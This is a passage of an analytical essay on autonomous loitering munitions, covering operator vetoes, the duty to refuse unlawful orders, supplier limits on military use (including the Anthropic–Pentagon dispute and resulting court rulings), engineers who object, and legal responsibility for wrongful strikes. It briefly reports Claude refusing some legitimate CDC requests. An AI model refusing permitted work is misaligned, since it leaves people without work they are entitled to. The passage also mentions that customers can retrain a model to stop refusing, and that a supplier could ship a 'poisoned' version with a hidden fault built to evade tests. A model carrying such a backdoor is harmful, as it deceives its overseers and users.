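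The evidence for adding a second reviewer is the weakest. In the one clear example, commanders introduced a second look, but the F/A-18 was still lost. Two people who trust the same score on the same screen may make the same mistake, just as two munitions running the same classifier may. According to the Tornado inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft, so the second reviewer should watch separate drone footage of the road. That reviewer should also be able to stop the attack without the first reviewer's agreement. This arrangement takes time, so it suits a munition that circles before it dives.

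None of these measures makes up for a dive that is too short. The developer should give the operator enough time and a usable picture, and the armed force should then test trained crews under those conditions. If crews still let too many mistaken attacks through, the commander should plan as if the operator had no veto and limit the search to a smaller area or a shorter time. Hawley warns that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

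### Refusing an order from behind a screen

Soldiers have a duty under customary international law to disobey a clearly unlawful order. The Statute of the International Criminal Court also denies the defence of superior orders to anyone who obeys a manifestly unlawful order. The standard is high because armies can't function if soldiers reopen every disputed judgement. An order to send the munitions against a hospital full of patients, or to load a profile that hunts down the wounded, would meet the standard, but an order to search a road with slightly more traffic than expected probably would not.

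A person ordered to attack with a rifle or a piloted drone often sees whom the attack will harm. The operator of the munitions may see only coordinates, a time limit and the name of a target profile. An order to search 900 square kilometres looks much the same on a screen whether the roads are empty or full of lorries. To recognise that the order is unlawful, the operator also needs the traffic report and the test results for crane lorries. If an armed force withholds these, the operator can hardly fulfil the duty to refuse unlawful orders, and the force should not treat the operator's silence as a sign that the attack was lawful.

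Operators also find it harder to refuse an attack under a veto, because they have to act to stop it and need a working link to do so. Their last reliable chance to refuse is therefore before launch, when they should ask where the munitions will search, what else there might match the target profile, and whether a stop command will arrive in time.

After launch, new facts may mean that a lawful order should no longer be carried out. If a lorry appears on a road the commander expected to be empty, the operator who stops the munition is fulfilling the duty to call off an attack on a civilian target, and does not need to find that the commander's order was unlawful. The mission order should state this and allow the operator to stop an attack on reasonable doubt without first asking permission, because there may be no time to ask, as in the twelve-second example.

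An operator who has learned to trust the machine may doubt what they see, and a junior soldier may be reluctant to stop an attack on a suspicion if doing so wastes an expensive munition. Commanders can make refusal easier by reviewing stopped attacks without punishing honest mistakes, and by giving operators a military lawyer to call before launch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the possibility that people will refuse unethical orders among the constraints on traditional weapons. If one operator can launch forty munitions, a commander who wants an unlawful attack needs only one person to obey, where forty drone pilots might once have had to agree.

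## Restrictions that suppliers place on military customers

Months before an operator can refuse to launch the munitions, the company that supplies their software can refuse to sell it, or sell it only for certain uses. Suppose a company licenses a model that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures, on condition that nobody uses it to choose targets unless a person approves each strike. If a contractor loads the model into the loitering munitions and the army sends them into the valley without such approval, they have broken the licence. The company will probably never know, because the munitions send their data to the army, which keeps its mission records secret.

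### What a supplier can see and stop

| Means | What the supplier can see | What it can stop | Once the customer runs the software itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sale | The buyer and the stated purpose | Direct delivery, but not resale | Too late |
| Contract terms | What the customer reports or an audit finds | Nothing directly; it can sue or end the contract | Terms still bind, but breaches stay hidden |
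| Published use policy | The same | Only what a contract makes binding | The same |
| Safeguards in the model | Nothing, unless records come back | Requests that the model refuses | They work until someone retrains the model |
| Hosting the model | Accounts, volumes and perhaps content | Any request or account | Lost |
| Cleared staff on site | What the customer shows them | Little, though they can object | Perhaps the only view left |
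| Monitoring | Suspicious requests | Misuse, if someone can act on the alert | The records stay with the customer |
| Withdrawing service | Whether the account is still active | Hosted services, support and new versions | The existing copy keeps working |

A supplier may see very little of what happens on a military network. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a special version of the American company Anthropic's language model Claude, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't view the department's prompts. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. The company also can't alter or shut down a copy once it is in place. The court therefore called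 Anthropic's usage policy for the department "a purely contractual limit".

Safeguards built into a model work without anyone monitoring its use, but they can block legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Weapons pose a harder problem because a harmless request and a forbidden one can look the same. An analyst counting traffic and a program selecting targets may both send the model a request to list the vehicles in a picture. A small classifier on board a munition can't refuse requests, and a customer who has a model's files can usually train it to stop refusing.

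Hosting gives a supplier far more power, as Microsoft showed in 2025. In May it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again and, without opening the customer's files, found support for parts of the report in its own business records, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. In September it disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit.

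Microsoft could do this because the data was on its machines. Even so, it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. The withdrawal also did not destroy the recordings, which a customer can move elsewhere.

Contractual restrictions are weaker when the supplier doesn't deal with the military directly. Claude reached the defence department through other companies' platforms, and those companies, rather than the department, agreed to Anthropic's policy. A restriction then reaches the person who loads the munition only if every subcontract along the way includes it. Even so, a contractor's lawyer who reads the licence may stop the project, and an engineer who objects can cite it.

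### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The defence department worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

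Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI's abilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that these proposals came from knowledge of the models and did not second-guess how it conducted operations. Anthropic also held that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A limit based on reliability should lapse once tests show that the model is reliable enough, but a limit based on values might remain.

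The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its objection was to a company having a say at all. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later wrote that the company was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. Michael also made two more specific complaints:

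- Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policies themselves.
- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not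 object to that use.

If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the department had a fair complaint about the exception procedure. Under a flat ban, an officer can plan to use another system, but planning is harder when the officer has to phone for an exception and nobody knows whether it will be granted. A supplier willing to make exceptions should write the conditions for them into the contract.

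The wording of the ban was also vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* links the dispute to the lack of a settled definition of "autonomous weapons". A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves unclear whether Claude may help guide a drone that could choose its own targets but whose crew marks each one by hand. It probably allows Claude to rank targets for an officer who approves them after a few seconds' thought.

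### The government's response

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

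Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the defence department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

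### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under a defence procurement law, section 3252 |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the separate exclusion under a 2018 supply chain security law |
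| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and set aside the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this covers covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The risk assessment had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the department's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban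 contractors from all business with Anthropic. The department could still buy AI from other suppliers.

The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed copies, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

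The appeals court accepted a version of that second argument. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority's test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department can't use old versions indefinitely. The majority also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

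Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law was aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception and did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under these definitions, almost any company that trains a model to refuse certain requests could count as a supply chain risk.

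The majority has a point that a customer who depends on new versions of a model also depends on whoever trains them. But the department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before approving it, which should reveal whether it refuses ordinary military work. The tests are less likely to reveal a hidden fault designed to evade them. Every supplier of trained models poses that risk, and a company's public refusal of a contract term is weak evidence that it would plant such a fault.

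On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, based on three earlier cases, that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

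As of early December, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, but the section 3252 designation does not. The exclusion keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. Civilian agencies may use them. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to run an autonomous weapon.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By its own account, the contract allows the department to use the model for all lawful purposes, but the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safeguards in place and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing,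 so any later loosening of those rules would not apply.

The contract's clause on weapons may forbid very little. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control, so an approved autonomous weapon could comply with both the directive and the contract. Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was not a neutral judge, because his company was a rival that had just lost the customer.

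Running the model only in the cloud is a more substantial limit. A model in a data centre can't select a munition's target once the enemy has jammed the munition's radio link. But it could still choose the search area beforehand, or direct a group of munitions while their links work.

Google's terms are known less directly, through press reports from spring 2026. These described an agreement for classified work that allows any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that the model is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. If those reports are right, Google accepted much the same terms as OpenAI, since a statement of intended use is weaker than a ban and the customer would judge what oversight is appropriate.

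In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed its whole list of uses it would not pursue. It committed instead to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law, and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

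The pledge lasted nearly seven years, and Google could drop it without anyone's consent. Outsiders who want to rely on a supplier's restraint should therefore look for the limit in a signed contract, which the supplier can't change alone. A contract gives less protection than it seems to when the customer wants the limit removed, as it does here.

### Does "any lawful use" leave any limit that law does not?

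Suppliers place almost no restrictions on the purposes for which a military may use their products. International humanitarian law still applies, so an indiscriminate search of a busy road is as unlawful with a licensed model as with any other, but suppliers add nothing to that rule.

A clause that permits any lawful use is in one respect looser than the rules the Pentagon already follows. Directive 3000.09 is policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it and a deputy can waive parts of it. If the department fielded the munitions without the senior approval the directive requires, it would break its own policy but not necessarily any law, and a supplier that had accepted the clause would have no grounds to complain. A contract can close this gap by naming the policy and the date of the applicable version, as OpenAI says it did.

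The clause also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the customer's lawyers will decide, using facts that the supplier can't see, so a government that interprets the law loosely would still be using the product as agreed.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, a supplier can still influence how well its product works. It can document that its vehicle classifier confuses crane lorries with launchers, ask for the results of field tests, and require a new test before anyone moves the model from a headquarters computer to a munition. Those three terms would protect more lorry drivers than a ban that the supplier couldn't check. A supplier may also decline to renew the contract. After Hegseth's order of January 2026, though, a company that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon has little room to negotiate over what the military uses it for.

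### Should companies set limits at all?

The best reason to let suppliers restrict how military customers use a model is that suppliers know things about it that the customers don't. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude and studied how it fails. A general-purpose language model may do very well on a staff paper and then misread an unusual image, and officers who have seen only the staff paper may trust it too much.

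The Pentagon also tests the model, and it knows far more about combat than the supplier does. The supplier's knowledge therefore justifies a warning, or a refusal until someone has done adequate tests, more easily than it justifies a permanent ban. A refusal forces someone to do those tests, whereas a warning is easy to ignore when a deadline is near.

A second reason is to avoid complicity, since people who build a tool share some moral responsibility for uses they could foresee and chose to permit, even if they never learn who was killed. This argument applies even when refusing won't change the outcome, just as a doctor can refuse to assist at an execution that will happen anyway. The argument is limited, however, because nearly everything an army buys contributes to killing. A company that sells maps and translation for targeting but refuses only the last step has drawn its line where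 its connection to the killing is most visible.

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. A supplier's contract can fill this gap quickly, but it can do so badly, because the company answers to its shareholders and negotiates in private.

The main objection, as Hegseth bluntly put it, is that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the same case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor whose product is critical to missions reserves control over lawful military uses.

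Anthropic's lawyer answered this objection at the oral argument in May by saying that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is convincing as long as the government is free to decline. A company that states its limits before the sale takes no decision away from voters or their representatives, because the government can buy elsewhere or build its own model. Democratic authority over the armed forces doesn't obviously include a right to every private product on any terms, although a legislature could pass a law that compels supply in an emergency. An elected government could also invoke that authority to demand help with something its legislature had never debated.

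The objection is much stronger once troops depend on the product. If a supplier withdrew a hosted model that a unit was using to track incoming missiles, people could die before anyone found a replacement. Thayer's worry about operational uncertainty is reasonable in that situation, though it may not apply to the Anthropic case, where the company could not switch off a deployed copy. A responsible supplier would give up any right to cut off service during an operation and promise enough notice for the customer to change systems. The June 2026 White House memorandum already requires some of these commitments.

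The last objection is that a rival will sell what the first company refuses. OpenAI's announcement on the night of the break makes this hard to dismiss, and a less careful firm might take the contract. But this objection and the one about wartime vetoes weaken each other. One company's refusal can't put the army in much danger if the army can replace it within days, but if replacement takes six months, as the phase-out period suggests, the refusal has an effect, at least for a while. A limit matters most when several leading suppliers hold to it, which is also when it takes the most power from the government.

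Companies therefore have a good case for limits that they set openly before the sale and tie to failures they can describe, but a poor one for approving operations one at a time. Even good limits cannot replace a rule that binds every supplier, because people at risk from a munition have no way of knowing whose model is in it.

### Engineers who object

The people who train the classifier may know about the crane lorries before their managers do. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, members must report signs that a system might cause harm, and may have to go outside their organisation if its leaders don't act. The code isn't law and binds only members, but the duty it describes is a sensible minimum. An engineer who finds the fault should put it in writing, make sure it reaches the state's legal reviewer, and refuse to sign a test report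 that leaves it out.

A civilian engineer who refuses to do any weapons work can resign, and a good one can usually find another job, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may face a court martial. For an engineer, refusing a project while staying in the job is riskier than resigning. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't prohibit, and the law seldom protects a moral objection to a customer. Google let its Maven contract lapse after the 2018 protest, but in 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

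American law protects employees who report wrongdoing better than those who refuse to take part in work. A federal statute forbids defence contractors to punish employees who disclose a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The disclosure must go to certain recipients, such as members of Congress, inspectors general or the managers responsible for investigating misconduct, and journalists are not among them. An engineer who told an inspector general that the company had hidden the crane problem from the army's testers would have a good claim to protection, but one who simply thought the munition immoral would not. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would help little in a dispute like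 Anthropic's.

Secrecy makes these restrictions harder to enforce. An engineer without a clearance may never find out that a model built to count traffic now selects targets. Even if a cleared engineer finds out, they may be unable to tell the colleagues who could confirm that the model isn't fit for selecting targets.

Employees can also speak as private citizens. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief "in Their Personal Capacities" supporting Anthropic in Washington, although both companies compete with it.

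No engineer should secretly weaken a model so that it fails in military use. Neither the crew relying on the model nor the civilians near anything it hit by mistake would know about the flaw. Henderson's dissent interpreted the supply chain law narrowly and would have protected open refusal, but even under that interpretation, hidden sabotage is what Congress meant to stop.

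## Who answers for unlawful harm

Suppose one of the loitering munitions dives on a crane lorry in the valley and kills its driver. The driver's family will want to know why it happened, and may need money to live on. The operator can say that they trusted the munition, the commander that they trusted the test report, and the engineers that they did not choose the road. Some philosophers think all these excuses could be valid when a weapon is autonomous, which would leave a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible for the death. Lawyers also worry that someone may be morally to blame without having committed a crime.

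### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) described the problem for learning machines in general. A manufacturer normally hands control of a machine to its user through the operating manual, and responsibility passes with that control. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since delivery.

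Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war, using the example of an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. Taken together, the argument runs like this:

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for each death.
2. People bear responsibility only for what they could sufficiently control and foresee.
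3. Developers can't predict or control what a weapon will do if it learns and makes its own choices.
4. Commanders don't control it either, because the order to launch does not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
5. The machine can't bear responsibility, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly bear responsibility for these deaths, and using such weapons is wrong.

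Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and no one answers for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow also concedes that using a weapon that is only somewhat unpredictable is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The loitering munitions are closer to this case than to the aircraft. Their classifier is fixed before launch and they do not choose their own aims, so Sparrow's argument barely applies to them. Critics argue that it fails even for much more independent machines.

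### Does each premise hold?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the first premise by comparing weapons with bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, an official must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, since a stronger bridge would have taken money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that morality requires. Someone is to blame if a weapon kills civilians because it falls short of that level or because a commander uses it outside its approved conditions, but there may be nobody to blame if the weapon meets the level and a rare error still kills a civilian.

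Their tolerance level for weapons requires that the risk to the other side's civilians be lower than the risk from an all-human force and as low as technology allows. To the objection that it is unfair for the attacker's soldiers to stay safe while foreign civilians bear the machine's mistakes, they answer that civilians also gain if the machine endangers them less than soldiers would, just as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but prevents worse floods.

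That answer needs a comparison that is very hard to make because, as Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Even if the munitions were safer than soldiers on average, they could be more dangerous in a district full of crane lorries. The bridge comparison still shows that a blameless death is possible, but a government can't invoke it without evidence from the kind of place where it used the weapon.

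A simpler reply to the premises about developers and commanders is that deploying an unpredictable weapon is itself the fault. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, whom their officers do not fully control and who can't bear full responsibility themselves. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is also negligent, however little control they have over the steering. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches munitions without finding out what else they might strike is at fault before any munition selects a target.

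Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines the commander's control more exactly. Commanders control an outcome if it would occur whenever they gave a certain order, in all relevantly similar situations, and would not occur if they did not give it. By that standard the commander controls whether there is any risk of a strike, but not whether this particular lorry is hit, because on a similar mission the munition might have hit another vehicle or none. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer did not control which captive died, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

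Having this control does not always make someone blameworthy. In another of Himmelreich's examples, a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision to take that risk, and perhaps apologise, but may have decided well. Almost any commander who could have refused to launch has this control, and therefore owes the driver's family an explanation. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on what the commander knew and could have found out.

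Others would assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, which they call a "blank check". That person would have a strong reason to read the test results, but accepting responsibility does not make someone guilty, and a court should not punish a general for a fault that an engineer hid. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility between the weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors. This is closer to how armed forces make decisions, but it works only if each person's share is clear before the attack.

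The fifth premise is the strongest, at least for any machine now in use. But the argument needs every premise, and in most realistic cases some person took a risk that they knew about or should have investigated. The responsibility gap is therefore a weak reason to ban weapons like loitering munitions, although holding those people responsible in court is harder.

### The operator and criminal intent

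Criminal courts often acquit, or never try, people who made terrible mistakes in war. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed the car was carrying a bomb. People had watched it for hours, but the Pentagon found that nobody had broken the law and punished no one.

War crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court confirmed in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga that foreseeing a harmful outcome and accepting the risk is not enough. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted to include recklessness. An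 operator who could stop a weapon's dive but accepts the risk of unlawful harm might therefore meet the Protocol's standard but not the Rome Statute's.

| What the operator thinks | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the munition to hit civilians | Guilty state of mind | Guilty state of mind |
| Is practically certain that it will | Guilty state of mind | Guilty state of mind |
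| Sees a serious risk and lets the attack continue | Not enough, on the court's present reading | Enough, if recklessness counts |
| Does not notice the risk, but should have | Not enough | Not enough |

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies two further obstacles. The treaties describe these crimes as actions, such as launching or directing an attack, but a supervising operator's offence may be a failure to act. Most national legal systems treat such a failure as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general rule of this kind from its text, and scholars disagree about the consequences.

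The other obstacle is that neither treaty defines a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing between military and civilian targets. Courts have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in the case of the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda. That charge is hard to apply to an operator who was careless about what the munition would hit but never aimed at a civilian.

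Counting recklessness as a guilty state of mind would help to convict an operator who sees a warning and disregards it, but not one who never sees the danger. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) concludes that even a looser standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what people know about the risk. Extending war crimes to every careless mistake would go too far, because it would give a tired operator the same label as someone who deliberately attacks civilians. Military law can cover some of the cases in between. American service members, for instance, can be punished for neglecting their duties without having committed a war crime.

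### The commander and the "should have known" rule

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, fears that commanders will use AI as a pretext for surrendering responsibility for their own judgement. The doctrine of command responsibility does not fully address this concern. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates that the commander should have known about, but is not criminally liable for every death that they should have foreseen.

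To hold a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime, a prosecutor must establish that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known that the subordinate was committing or about to commit the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that a weapon can't take the subordinate's place. Effective control includes the ability to punish crimes or refer them for prosecution, and a commander can't discipline or court-martial a weapon. A weapon also can't form the intent that makes a killing a crime.

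The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias disagree. They argue that the weapon's unlawful act should be enough to make a commander responsible, much as a superior may be responsible for a soldier's act when the soldier has a personal excuse. Spadaro replies that excuses such as diminished mental capacity are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever have the required state of mind. Spadaro's reading is closer to the text of the Statute, which refers to forces and subordinates. It would also be unfair to convict commanders for a weapon's unpredictable error by treating the weapon as a disobedient soldier.

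Command responsibility still applies if the operator commits a crime, because the operator is a subordinate. If operators in one unit repeatedly let munitions strike vehicles they know are civilian, and the commander never reads the reports, the commander may be guilty of failing to stop them. If the operators honestly believed the vehicles were launchers, there was probably no crime for the commander to prevent. To convict the commander in that case, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal.

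### The developer and complicity

War crimes law applies to conduct connected with an armed conflict, but an engineer may have trained the classifier two years before the war, in another country. That distance also makes it harder to prove that the engineer's work caused a particular death. Courts could ask whether the death was a foreseeable result of the work, but Bo warns that even this test might fail if nobody can explain how the classifier works.

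Responsibility is clearest when the harm is deliberate. If the developer secretly designs the munition to target civilian lorries, the developer is using the soldiers who launch it in good faith to commit a crime. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent.

Most developers would at worst be accomplices. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner and a senior manager of the firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted their technician, who had no influence over the sales. The Rome Statute requires more than knowledge, since an accomplice must help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A manager who hides the crane problem to win a contract has a different purpose. If the operator and commander acted innocently, there may also be no crime for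 the manager to have assisted.

Ordinary criminal law fits this deception better. A false test report may be fraud against the government that bought the weapon, and some countries could treat the death as a reckless killing. These offences sound less serious than a war crime, but a prosecutor could prove them from documents without showing that anyone wanted the driver dead.

### The company and the contractor defence

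The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, not companies. The United States can prosecute a company for crimes its employees commit on its behalf, while Germany does not hold companies criminally liable. Bo's research, as summarised by the Asser Institute, suggests that civil claims and product liability may often be more useful than criminal charges. Someone injured by a defective product can usually sue its maker without proving intent.

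American weapons makers have a special defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

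- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

A developer who conceals that crane lorries match the launcher profile fails the third condition. The first condition is also difficult to meet for a trained classifier. If officials specified only that the munition must recognise 90% of launchers, and the developer chose the training pictures and the method, it is doubtful that the government approved the feature that caused the mistake. A developer who disclosed the fault and built what officials asked for has a much stronger defence, which is reasonable because those officials accepted the risk.

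The driver's family may lose even if the *Boyle* defence fails. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that Congress had kept the government immune from claims arising from combat and that this also barred the claims against the manufacturers. American courts have since disagreed about how far such protection extends to contractors. Product liability is therefore a better remedy for soldiers injured by their own weapons than for foreign civilians injured by them.

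### The state and war torts

Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified a guilty soldier, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm done in a war more than twenty years earlier, in a case the Congolese government had brought in 1999. Individual victims can't sue in that court, and if they sue in another country's courts, the state can usually claim immunity for its armed forces' conduct.

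States owe reparation only for unlawful acts, and lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is unlawful. Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the victims of Iran Air Flight 655. Whether a family receives such a payment may depend on publicity or diplomacy.

The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation even if no crime was committed. Her first version, in 2016, would have made states pay for serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons, even if no individual had intended the violations. A broader version in 2022 would cover civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts, with any weapon.

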